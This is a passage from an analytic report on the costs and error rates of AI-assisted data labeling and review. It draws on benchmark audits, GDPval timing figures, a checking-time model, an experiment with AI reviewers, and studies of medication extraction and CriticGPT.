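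The developer also needs fewer reference labels. If there are only two possible labels, items on which the protocols agree can't affect the difference between their error rates, so independent experts need to review only the 25 or so items on which the protocols differ, at a cost of about $1,000. The review shows how much better one protocol is than the other, but not how often both are wrong, which a safety decision may depend on.

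Some buyers need to show that an error rate is below a limit q. If the true rate were exactly q, the chance that k audited labels are all right would be (1 − q)ᵏ. This chance falls below 5% when k reaches about 3/q, so about 3/q audits with no errors support the claim with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 error-free audits. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000, which cost $120,000 at $40 each. In Lijo's example, checking an AI's drafts stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% are defective, and showing that the rate is that low takes 352 checked drafts with no defects.

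The rule allows no mistakes in the sample, but even good protocols make some. A protocol whose true error rate is half the limit q has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3/q audits without a mistake. If the developer allows one mistake, the sample must grow to about 4.7/q audits.

### What a wrong label costs

Lijo gives no standard price for an error because a wrong figure in a board memo does not cost the same as a wrong colour on a slide. A developer can still reasonably estimate the price from where the label will be used.

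In a training set of thousands of labels, errors scattered at random over choices between two answers weaken the signal from each label. To learn the same preference, the developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as if there were no errors, where e is the error rate. A 7% error rate therefore requires about 14% more labels than a 4% rate. At $3.30 per label, the additional labels cost about 48 cents for each label in the original batch. That batch has three more errors per hundred labels than it would at 4%, so each additional wrong label costs about $16. At that price, which is far below $557, the model alone would be the cheapest of the three protocols.

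The estimate fails if the errors follow a pattern. If raters consistently prefer confident medical answers, even wrong ones, buying more labels from them would only reinforce that preference in the model. The cost would then be whatever it takes to notice the problem and retrain the model, plus any harm in the meantime.

A wrong answer in a benchmark, a standard set of test items, affects the score of every model tested on it. If 10% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that is always right will score about 90%. The harm depends on how people use the score. Errors that lower every model's score by a similar amount do little harm to someone choosing between models, but they mislead someone who wants to know whether a model has reached a certain level of ability. Developers can sometimes use a small audited sample to correct an average score statistically, without fixing each item.

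Errors in safety decisions cost the most, and the cost depends on the direction of the mistake. Suppose raters check 1,000 medical answers, of which 20 are dangerous. Marking a dangerous answer as safe costs $5,000 later, while marking a safe answer as dangerous costs $10 for a second look.

| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 40 | 70 |
| Dangerous answers marked safe | 15 | 2 |
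| Safe answers marked dangerous | 25 | 68 |
| Later cost of the errors | $75,250 | $10,680 |

Protocol A is more accurate on average, at 96% against 93%, but its mistakes cost seven times as much. A rater who marked everything as safe would be right 98% of the time but miss all 20 dangerous answers.

A random audit gives little information about such errors. A sample of 500 of these answers would contain about ten dangerous ones. If the protocol caught all ten, the developer could claim with 95% confidence only that the protocol misses fewer than 26% of dangerous answers. To get a tighter bound, the developer has to collect more dangerous answers, for example by having experts write some, and audit those separately.

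### Three benchmark audits

In 2026, OpenAI and the research organisation Epoch AI re-examined benchmarks that developers use to track what models can do. The two that OpenAI examined are built from real changes to software projects. The model reads a description of a problem and edits the code, and hidden tests check whether the edit works. These tests serve as the reference label.

In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench benchmark, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's second review, which covered 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team confirmed every problem the engineers reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks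 were materially flawed. In one of them, the hidden tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed.

Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and failed all of these would score 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so little room for improvement remained. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were invalid, depending on how strictly one judges them. The true share may be even higher than 16.4%, because OpenAI checked only tasks that a model had trouble with, and tasks with overly lenient tests would mostly be among the 362 it did not check.

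After recommending that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI audited that benchmark too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined 731 tasks and flagged 286. For each flagged task, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinion before seeing the AI's analysis. The researcher working with the agents found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249.

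| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the benchmark | 500 | 731 | 350 |
| How the auditors chose items | Tasks that o3 often failed | Automated filter | AI-assisted review |
| Items for human review | 138 | 286 | Not stated |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task | Five engineers per task, and a researcher with AI agents | Not stated |
| Items with errors | 82 | 249 by the engineers' count, 200 by the researcher's | 147 |

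The best model had scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, but the engineers had left only 66% of the tasks unflagged, so it must have passed about a hundred of the broken ones. In 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers judged the main problem to be tests so incomplete that partial solutions passed. The errors therefore inflated some results and lowered others, and adding a fixed number of points can't correct the score. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. It says that benchmark results inform its deployment and safety decisions, so these errors could lead to a wrong decision about a release.

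OpenAI doesn't report what either audit cost, but the number of reviews allows a rough guess. If each review took an hour at $100, the 828 or more reviews of SWE-bench Verified would have cost about $83,000, or $1,000 per flawed task. The 1,430 engineer reviews of SWE-bench Pro would have cost about $143,000, or $570 per broken task. Hundreds of dollars seems a plausible price for finding one bad item, and it is small compared with the cost of developers relying on a misleading score for a year.

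FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. The corrected version, released on 12 June, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, so expert labels on very hard items can be wrong nearly half the time in some detail that matters. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that all scores rose while the ranking of models stayed similar, so the old errors distorted the scores much more than the ranking.

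Epoch does not identify the human reviewers or report the cost. Solving a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, so a thorough check by hand would probably cost hundreds of dollars per problem. In *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), four doctoral students in mathematics received $26 per review of a research-level problem, but they judged only whether the statement was clear and complete, and did not verify an answer.

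### Catching errors early or late

OpenAI re-examined SWE-bench Verified about 18 months after its release, when developers had already reported many scores on it. Chandramouli, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* that labeling projects should do more of their checking at the start. They offer a mathematical model but say they have not tested their hypothesis by experiment.

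In their model, an AI drafts the labels, an annotator corrects them and a reviewer checks the result. An additional check can come before the annotator, between the annotator and the reviewer, or at the end. Wherever it comes, the final error rate is

e₀(1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − d)

Here e₀ is the error rate of the drafts, and a, b and d are the chances that the annotator, the reviewer and the additional check catch a given error. If 15% of drafts are wrong, the annotator catches 60% of the errors and the reviewer catches half of the rest, 3% of the labels are still wrong. An additional check that catches half of the errors that reach it lowers this to 1.5%, whether it comes first or last. Its position changes the final error rate only if it catches a larger share of the errors at one stage than at another, and Chandramouli and colleagues know of no study that has measured this.

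The cost depends on when the check happens. Suppose annotation costs $5 per item and review costs $3. In a batch of 1,000, an early check that catches half of the 150 wrong drafts stops 75 before anyone has worked on them, which saves up to $600. A check at the end saves none of that, because people have already done the work. Saving the full $600 is possible only if a machine can redo the flagged drafts. If a person has to label them from scratch, most of the saving disappears, and every correct draft that the check flags adds to the cost.

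The model also leaves out the annotator's reaction to the early check. Annotators who know that drafts have passed a check may trust them more and review them less carefully. If this lowered their catch rate from 60% to 40%, the final error rate would be 2.25%, which is 50% higher than the formula predicts. The model does not include errors that annotators add themselves either, and only a later check can catch those.

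## Checking a draft against doing the work

An annotator who corrects an AI's drafts has to judge whether each draft is right and repair it when it isn't. A draft is worth having only if both steps together cost less than doing the work from scratch. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, reports figures for both sides of this comparison. Its tasks are whole pieces of professional work, but the same comparison applies to a draft label.

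### What OpenAI timed

OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years of experience from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, accounting and engineering. They turned work from their own jobs into tasks, each with a request, any files it needed and a finished product. One accounting task is to prepare a profit-and-loss report for a music tour. The cost figures cover the 220 tasks OpenAI has made public.

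The professionals reported how long each task takes, and other experts in the same occupation checked those reports. The average is 404 minutes, or nearly seven hours. Patwardhan and colleagues valued this time at the median US wage for the occupation, which gives $361 per task.

Several AI models then attempted the tasks. Experts from the relevant occupation ranked each model's product against the professional's without being told which was which, while software recorded their time. An expert grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, worth $86. Patwardhan and colleagues use this as the time it takes to review a draft, so judging the work costs about a quarter as much as doing it.

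### One try, then the expert takes over

Let H be the time the expert needs to do the task alone, R the time to review a draft, M the time the model takes to write one, and w the chance that the draft is good enough. The expert always waits for the draft and reviews it. If it fails, which has a chance of 1 − w, the expert then does the whole task. The expected time is

T₁ = M + R + (1 − w)H

For w, Patwardhan and colleagues use the model's win rate, or how often graders preferred its product to the professional's. GPT-5 won 39.0% of the time and took about four and a half minutes per draft. If nobody checks the draft, GPT-5 is about 90 times faster than the expert. With one try and a review, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times faster than the expert's 404 minutes.

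GPT-4o wrote drafts in just over a minute, but they won only 12.5% of the time. The expert spent 109 minutes reviewing each draft and still had to do the task in seven cases out of eight. The expected time is about 464 minutes, an hour longer than working alone.

Setting T₁ below H shows when a draft helps:

w > (M + R)/H

For GPT-5 the right-hand side is 113.5/404, about 28%. GPT-4o was far below that level, and o4-mini, at 29.1%, was barely above it. The model's speed hardly matters because almost all of the 113.5 minutes is review.

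### Repeated tries

An expert who rejects a draft can also ask for another. The second draft is necessary only if the first fails, the third only if the first two fail, and so on, so the chance of needing draft number k is (1 − w)ᵏ⁻¹. If the expert gives up after n drafts and does the task alone, the expected time is

Tₙ = (M + R)[1 + (1 − w) + … + (1 − w)ⁿ⁻¹] + (1 − w)ⁿH

The bracket is a geometric series that sums to (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ)/w. If the expert never gives up, (1 − w)ⁿ goes to zero and the expected time is (M + R)/w. For GPT-5 that is 113.5/0.39, or 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times faster than working alone.

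If we write A for (M + R)/w, the formula becomes Tₙ = A + (1 − w)ⁿ(H − A). Each extra try moves the expected time closer to A, so extra tries save time only if A is smaller than H. GPT-4o needs eight drafts on average for one success, so its A is about 880 minutes, more than twice as long as the task itself.

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up if nobody checks | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, repeated tries | Cost saving factor, one try | Cost saving factor, repeated tries |
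|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

A figure below 1 means the expert loses time or money by using the model. OpenAI said in its announcement of the study that models could do these tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than experts, which corresponds to the column that assumes nobody checks the model's work.

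### Why wages hardly matter and the reviewer's price does

The cost formula is the same, with dollars in place of minutes. GPT-5's inference cost about $0.76 per task, so one try costs $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307, compared with $361 for the expert alone.

Patwardhan and colleagues point out that median wages probably understate what such experienced people cost. Their figures work out at about $54 an hour, well below the $130 or more that doctors can earn from labeling. But correcting this would barely change the ratio. If every wage doubles, the review, the redone work and the expert's own price all double, and only the 76 cents stays the same, so the ratio rises from 1.176 to 1.178. It would not exceed 1.179 however high wages went.

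A cheaper reviewer changes the ratio much more, because the saving applies to only one part of the cost. If someone could review the drafts for $43 instead of $86, the ratio would rise from 1.18 to 1.37 with one try and from about 1.6 to 3.2 with repeated tries.

The cheaper reviewer also has to judge as well as the expert. Suppose he wrongly accepts five more bad drafts per hundred than the expert does. The developer saves $43 on each review, plus an average of about $18 per task because nobody redoes those five. That is about $61 per task, or $1,220 for each extra error, so the cheaper reviewer is the better choice only if a bad deliverable later costs less than that.

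### Testing the assumptions

GDPval's formula counts a full redo for every draft that does not beat the professional's own work. Few experts would redo a good report from scratch because one table has the wrong format. Lijo replaces this assumption with a range. If every failed draft needs a full redo, the speed-up for GPT-5 is 1.12. If fixing a failed draft takes no time, the expert spends only 4.5 minutes waiting and 109 minutes reviewing, and the speed-up is 404/113.5, or 3.56. The true figure for one try is between these two, if the other numbers are right.

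For GDPval, OpenAI asked more experts to rate GPT-5's work on the tasks it had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common was "acceptable but subpar". If an expert redid only that 29% of failures and used the other drafts unchanged, about 18% of tasks would need redoing. The expected time would be about 185 minutes, a speed-up of 2.2. This estimate treats every draft that didn't win as a loss and accepts work somewhat worse than the professional's, so it answers a slightly different question, but probably one closer to what a manager would ask.

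The remaining assumptions do not all favour the model. The 404 minutes come from the professionals' own reports, whereas software timed the reviews. If the professionals overstated their times by 39%, the true average would be 291 minutes and the whole saving would disappear. GDPval's summary table gives a different mean for the same tasks, 9.49 hours, with a median of 5 hours. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study of the same 220 tasks, gives a median of only 2.34 hours, apparently from newer time records. A few very long tasks pull up the mean, so the lower median doesn't prove that the 404 is wrong, but it is a reason to doubt it.

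The formula leaves out the time spent writing the prompt, because every GDPval task comes with a complete description. One try saves the expert 44 minutes on average, so the saving disappears if the prompt takes longer than that to write. GPT-5's work got worse when OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their length, so an expert can't simply write shorter prompts to save time. *Management as AI superpower*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing that applies GDPval's figures to delegation, does count prompting time, and notes that several hours with an AI can be worthwhile if the task would otherwise take ten.

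| Assumption about GPT-5, one try | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| GDPval's own figures | 1.12 |
| The task really takes the expert half as long | 0.85 |
| Writing the prompt takes 30 minutes | 1.04 |
| The expert redoes only bad or catastrophic drafts | 2.2 |
| Repairs take no time | 3.56 |

The calculation also multiplies averages as though every task were alike. GPT-5 and the other models won most often on tasks of up to two hours and less often as tasks got longer. The expert therefore most often has to redo the long tasks, where a success would save most, so the average formula overstates the saving. Differences between tasks also make repeated tries look worse. If the model can never do a particular task, an expert who keeps asking will review drafts forever, and Erol and colleagues' cost-of-pass is infinite. Patwardhan and colleagues stress a bias in the other direction, since an expert learns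 from a failed draft, improves the prompt and reviews the next draft faster.

The weakest assumption is that review is perfect. GDPval's graders agreed only 71% of the time, and when new experts took a second look at GPT-5's losses, about 23% of their ratings favored the model's product. Reviewers must therefore be rejecting some good drafts and accepting some bad ones. About 3% of the losses, or up to 2% of all drafts, were catastrophic failures, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, and the formula leaves out the cost of missing one. Nobody measured how many errors remained after review, so the break-even price of an error can't be calculated from GDPval.

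The 109 minutes may also be too high or too low as a review time. GDPval's graders compared at least two products and wrote detailed justifications, which is more than a working reviewer does. They also read the request and source files for the first time, and an expert who then redoes the task wouldn't have to read them again. But a grader who only has to say which report is better may not trace every figure to its source.

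### Newer models and the same ceiling

GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and newer ones do much better on these tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These figures count ties as well as wins, so they aren't comparable with GPT-5's 39.0%, but a tie is arguably good enough to use. If an expert accepts 84.9% of drafts and everything else stays the same, trying the model once takes about 175 minutes, a speed-up of 2.3, and trying it repeatedly gives a speed-up of 3.0. A model that never failed would reach only 3.56 unless review also got faster.

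Better models no longer always cost under a dollar per task. Zeinali and colleagues ran five open models on rented hardware at average costs of $0.86 to $4.12 per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, costs $7.09 per task at its highest effort setting, though that figure is for coding tasks from a different test. Putting $7.09 into the GDPval formula with GPT-5's win rate would lower the one-try cost factor only from 1.18 to 1.15, because the $86 review still makes up most of the cost.

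Zeinali and colleagues also recorded experts doing the tasks with AI, which GDPval did not. These experts used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 in an ordinary chat window, and their recorded time includes prompting, waiting, review and correction. They took about 23% less time than experts working without AI, a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Their work also seems to have been better. An AI judge found that GLM 5.2, an open model working by itself, matched the AI-assisted work only about half as often as it matched the unaided work.

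A speed-up of 1.3 is near the bottom of Lijo's range, despite the better models. But the 95% interval runs from 5% more time to 46% less, so the data are consistent with no saving. Different people did the work with and without AI, so the estimate mixes the effect of the AI with differences between the experts. The supporting calculation also counts only the tasks on which GLM 5.2 matched the assisted expert, so the 23% saving may not hold for all 220 tasks.

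### How long to check

GDPval treats review as a fixed 109 minutes. In practice the expert decides how long to look, and Lijo offers a model of that decision. It uses these quantities, all in minutes except q:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Time spent writing the prompt and waiting | Does not affect the choice |
| V | Time spent checking the draft | The worker chooses |
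| q | Share of drafts that contain an error | 10% |
| κ | Average time it takes to find an error that is there | 5 |
| f | Time to fix an error after finding it | 10 |
| L | Error price | 600 |

The worker always spends at least P + V minutes, so the speed-up over doing the task alone can never exceed H/(P + V). In GDPval this limit is 3.56, and a better draft cannot raise it while V stays the same.

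To find the best V, Lijo borrows a rule from the theory of searching for ships and aircraft. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

With κ at 5 minutes, the worker finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15. After V minutes, a share q·e^(−V/κ) of drafts still contains an unfound error. The next minute of checking finds one with a chance of about that share divided by κ, and each find saves L − f minutes. Another minute is therefore worthwhile only while the remaining share is above

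q* = κ/(L − f)

In the example q* is 5/590, or about 0.85%. A worker who starts from a 10% error rate keeps checking until the remaining share has fallen to 0.85%, which takes

V = κ ln(q/q*) = 5 × ln(11.8) ≈ 12.3 minutes

If drafts are wrong less often than q*, checking doesn't pay and the best V is zero.

| Drafts with an error | Checking time | Errors left after checking | Total cost per draft, including repairs and missed errors |
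|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% | 25.8 minutes |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 18.3 minutes |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% | 11.6 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% | 5.9 minutes |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% | 3.0 minutes |

When the share of bad drafts, q, falls from 30% to 0.5%, the final error rate (third column) falls surprisingly little, from 0.85% to 0.5%. A worker who knows that the drafts have improved checks them less and always stops at the same remaining risk. The improvement saves time instead, about 11.5 minutes for each tenfold fall in q, as long as the drafts still need checking.

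In the pipeline model of Chandramouli and colleagues, annotators catch a fixed share of errors. Cleaner drafts lead to more accurate labels if annotators spend the same time on every draft, but mostly to faster labeling if they spend less time when they expect fewer errors.

Making errors easier to find reduces both checking time and the errors that remain. If the draft comes with its sources and κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the worker with 10% bad drafts checks for 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3 and leaves errors in 0.42% of drafts instead of 0.85%. A developer with a fixed budget could therefore get more from an assistant that shows its evidence than from one that is slightly more accurate.

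The formulas assume that each draft contains at most one error that matters, every repair is sound, and the worker never raises a false alarm. The search rule also assumes that the worker never runs out of places to look, but a brief with nine figures has only nine things to check. When Lijo tried other search rules, checking time no longer followed the formula. If the worker stops at the first error instead of reading the whole draft, the remaining error rate falls from 0.84% when 2% of drafts are bad to 0.60% when 30% are, so slightly more errors get through when drafts are better.

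### Trusting the draft too much

The worker in the model knows how often drafts are wrong. Suppose instead that she believes 3% of drafts contain an error when 30% do. She checks each draft for 6.3 minutes instead of 17.8 and makes fewer repairs, which saves about 12 minutes per draft. But 8.5% of her drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. Each error wastes 600 minutes, so the 7.6 extra errors per hundred drafts add about 46 minutes per draft, for a net loss of about 33 minutes.

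The general formula for the loss, when the worker believes that errors are m times rarer than they are and still checks a little, is

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

With κ = 5 and m = 10 this gives 33.5 minutes. A worker who makes the opposite mistake, believing that errors are ten times more common than they are, has m = 0.1 and loses only 7 minutes in unnecessary checking. Being too suspicious of a draft therefore wastes much less time than being too trusting. The direction of the result doesn't depend on the search rule, because under any rule a worker who expects fewer errors will check no longer than before and let at least as many errors through.

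### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions with AI reviewers, because an experimenter can set the error rate of the drafts and decide what the reviewer is told about it. Each draft gave three companies' revenue, net income and operating margin for the quarter that ended in June 2026. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some drafts, such as a number from an earlier period or one with two digits swapped, and left the others correct. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time and needed nine lookups to check a whole draft. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

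In one experiment, 12 of 40 drafts (30%) contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked every draft and let no errors through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made no lookups on 29 of the drafts and missed nine of the 12 wrong figures, so 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Based on the times given in the instructions, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes per draft but added 135 minutes per draft later.

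The reviewer missed errors only when it hadn't opened the relevant line. A warning didn't help much. In a third version, Lijo again gave the reviewer the 3% figure but told it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the reviewer described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs still contained an error. For developers who use one model to review another's labels, withholding a flattering accuracy figure may be safer than adding a caution to it.

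The results also contradict the model's prediction that checking rises gradually with the error rate. In 96% of the reviews for which Lijo gave the true rate, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. Three in four reviewers checked nothing at a 2% error rate, and every reviewer checked everything at 10% or higher. The reviewers seem to have worked out the break-even point implied by their instructions and acted on it, which is sensible but isn't evidence about how people behave.

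Review can also add cost and time without removing any errors. The drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Having Sonnet review its drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and neither arrangement left an error. Lijo therefore had only planted errors to study, and these may be easier to spot than natural ones. When reviewers had between one and nine lookups, they caught 89% of the planted errors that used another company's figure, compared with 44% to 67% of the other kinds.

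The evidence is also thin because it comes from one reviewing model on one kind of task, in an unreviewed preprint by a single author who works on AI software. He fixed his hypotheses before the main run, which is reassuring. But the study includes no people, and human reviewers might behave differently, for example by checking a little of everything or getting bored after fifty clean drafts.

### When a draft label is worth checking

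GDPval's condition for a useful draft, w > (M + R)/H, applies to labels with one change when a label has only two possible values. An expert who finds such a draft wrong already knows the right answer and has nothing to redo, so the saving depends almost entirely on how much quicker it is to check a label than to make one. A label with more content, such as a list of errors or a written assessment, is closer to a GDPval task, because a bad draft can leave the expert with most of the work to do.

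In the earlier invented example, the expert's time costs $2 a minute and the model gets 12% of items wrong. Suppose the model's draft quotes its sources, and the expert takes 2 minutes on average to find an error in it.

| Protocol | Cost per label | Residual error |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone, 10 minutes | $20.00 | 4.0% |
| Expert checks the draft for 3 minutes | $6.30 | 2.7% |
| Expert checks the draft for 1 minute | $2.30 | 7.3% |
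| Model alone | $0.30 | 12.0% |

The three-minute check is cheaper and more accurate than the expert alone, so it is the better of the two whatever a wrong label costs. The one-minute check saves another $4.00 per label but lets through 4.6 more errors per hundred labels, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong label costs less than about $87. The best checking time rises slowly with the cost of a wrong label, from zero below about $33 to 2.2 minutes at $100 and 6.8 minutes at $1,000.

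By the formula, 6.8 minutes of checking would leave only 0.4% of labels wrong, which is hard to believe of an expert who gets 4% wrong when working alone. Some of her mistakes come from misunderstandings, which she won't find by looking at the draft for longer. The formula covers only errors that a person would recognise on sight, so its error rates for long checks are too low.

Most of the saving disappears if checking a draft takes nearly as much work as labeling. If the draft gives only a verdict on a long medical answer, the expert has to read the whole answer and look up the same guidelines to check it. If that takes 9 minutes and catches the same share of errors as the three-minute check, the label costs $18.30 instead of $20.00, before any cost of preparing the drafts. The crowd workers who assigned themes to quotations probably also had to do nearly all the work of labeling to check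 a draft. A rater who gets quotations for the algae sentence has less to do, because the quotations replace most of the searching.

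## Assisted non-experts compared with experts

So far, an expert has checked the draft. A non-expert checking the same draft would cost much less per minute, but in the invented example she gets 7% of items wrong, compared with the expert's 4%. Few of the hundreds of published studies of people working with AI compare assisted non-experts with experts on the same items, so the size of the real gap is hard to establish.

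### What counts as a match

A trial can show that assisted non-experts match experts if it meets four conditions:

1. Both groups label the same items.
2. The reference labels come from people who saw neither the AI's output nor either group's answers.
3. The developer decides before the trial how many extra errors are acceptable.
4. The comparison covers the kinds of errors as well as their number.

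The margin, which is the acceptable increase in the error rate, should equal the saving per label divided by the cost of a wrong label, like the credit in the alternative annotator test. In the invented example, the assisted non-expert saves $16.70 per label, so the margin is about 1.7 percentage points if a wrong label costs $1,000 and 16.7 points if it costs $100.

Papers often report "no significant difference" between two groups, which is a much weaker claim than that the groups match. Suppose experts get 8 of 200 items wrong and assisted non-experts get 14 wrong. If we treat the two sets of labels as separate samples, the difference is not significant (p is about 0.19). But the 95% interval for the difference in error rates runs from 1.5 percentage points in the non-experts' favor to 7.5 points against them. A developer who loses $1,000 per error can't accept a possible 7.5 extra errors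 per hundred items, so the trial has not shown a match for that purpose, but one who loses $100 per error can accept them and should hire the non-experts.

A small trial is more likely to find "no significant difference", but it is less able to show that assisted non-experts match experts. If both groups truly get 4% of items wrong, a trial needs about 670 items per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a three-point gap, and about 6,000 to rule out a one-point gap. Fewer items are needed if both groups label the same ones.

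Experts may disagree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares PhD specialists, careful non-experts, crowd workers and language models on texts from earlier studies. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed. A non-expert who agrees with a specialist on 60% of those hard texts is doing about as well as a second specialist would. A developer who hires only one expert per item can't measure how often experts agree, and so can't make this comparison.

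Calderon and colleagues suggest a variant of their test for developers who have only one expert. The expert labels a subset, and the model and several non-experts label the same items. The test checks whether the model agrees with the expert more closely than the non-experts do, so the developer can decide who should label the rest. Assisted non-experts could be added as another group.

### Medication lists, where experts corrected the drafts

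Experts did all the correcting in *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (Goel, Gueta and colleagues, 2023), a Google study sometimes read as evidence for replacing them. Raters marked every medication in hospital discharge summaries, along with its dose, frequency, route and duration. The reference labels came from a public 2009 dataset, so they were independent of the AI.

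All seven raters had medical training, from medical assistant to attending physician. The three who did best on a pilot of 16 documents became the "experts" and the other four the "non-experts". A crowd worker would presumably do worse than these non-experts.

Google's PaLM 2 model drafted labels for 216 documents, and human raters labeled the same documents from scratch. An expert then corrected each human and model draft. The accuracy column below shows the F1 score, which combines the share of true details a rater found (recall) with the share of marked details that were right (precision). A perfect score is 1. The paper reports no wages, so the costs assume the vendor prices calculated earlier, $200 an hour for an expert and $77 for a non-expert. They exclude the cost of running the model.

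| Protocol | Documents | Minutes per document | F1 score | Labor cost per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 93 | 16.2 | 0.900 | $53.90 |
| Expert corrects the model's draft | The same 93 | 12.0 | 0.899 | $39.90 |
| Non-expert alone | 123 | 18.7 | 0.792 | $23.96 |
| Expert corrects the non-expert's draft | The same 123 | 30.4 in total | 0.909 | $63.09 |
| Expert corrects the model's draft | The same 123 | 10.8 | 0.912 | $36.10 |
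| Model alone | The same 123 | None | 0.805 | None |

The paper's main result is that the model cut human time by 58%, from 26.7 minutes for two people working in turn to 11.3 for one person with the model. An expert working alone was already as accurate as the assisted expert. Compared with that expert, the model saved 26% of the time, or about 4.2 minutes, which is worth $14 per document at $200 an hour.

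Inference could have used up much of that $14. Goel and colleagues don't give a price, but they ran the model on 64 of Google's TPU chips for about 9.5 minutes per document, or roughly ten chip-hours. Running documents one at a time probably left much of the hardware idle, and newer models are cheaper to run for the same quality, so a developer today would likely pay far less.

The non-experts' draft saved the expert no time. Correcting it took 11.7 minutes, compared with 10.8 minutes for the model's draft of the same documents. The two drafts had nearly the same F1 score but different errors. The non-experts missed 29% of the details and were usually right about those they marked. The model missed 15%, but 24% of what it marked was wrong. An expert needs about 17 seconds to add a missing detail and almost no time to delete a wrong one, so the model's errors took less time to fix. A missing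 drug could also do very different harm from an invented one if neither were corrected.

Nobody tried the protocol that matters most, in which a non-expert corrects the model's draft, so we can only put bounds on its value. If a non-expert took the same 12 minutes as the expert, the label would cost about $15 per document instead of $40. If the non-expert left five more errors per hundred details than the expert, each document, which has about 84 details, would contain about four extra errors. The $25 saving would then be worthwhile only if each extra error cost less than about $6.

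### Code reviews with CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI paper, tested whether an AI critic could improve the work of experienced but imperfect reviewers. Contractors from the pool that labels ChatGPT's training data reviewed short pieces of code that ChatGPT had written and described the problems they found. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per example.

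The critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that the researchers trained to write such reviews. Assisted contractors started with its comments already in the form and could delete, edit or add to them. To create known bugs, other contractors inserted subtle mistakes into working answers and checked that a critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then compared the reviews without knowing their source.

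CriticGPT alone caught many more of the hidden bugs than the contractors. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its reviews to the contractors' 63% of the time. They preferred assisted contractors' reviews to unassisted contractors' 60% of the time, so there is no sign that adding a person improved the overall rating. Assisted contractors' reviews were much more complete than unassisted contractors', but no more complete than CriticGPT's.

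Contractors working with CriticGPT invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did alone, but more than contractors working without it. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and rarely added new ones, which fits this result. They seem to have been better at spotting false alarms than at finding bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

Whether contractors count as experts depends on the example. McAleese and colleagues observed that many contractors didn't know the programming libraries involved, and they think it must be possible to find people who would outperform the model. The study did not include such people, so it can't show that the assisted contractors matched an expert.

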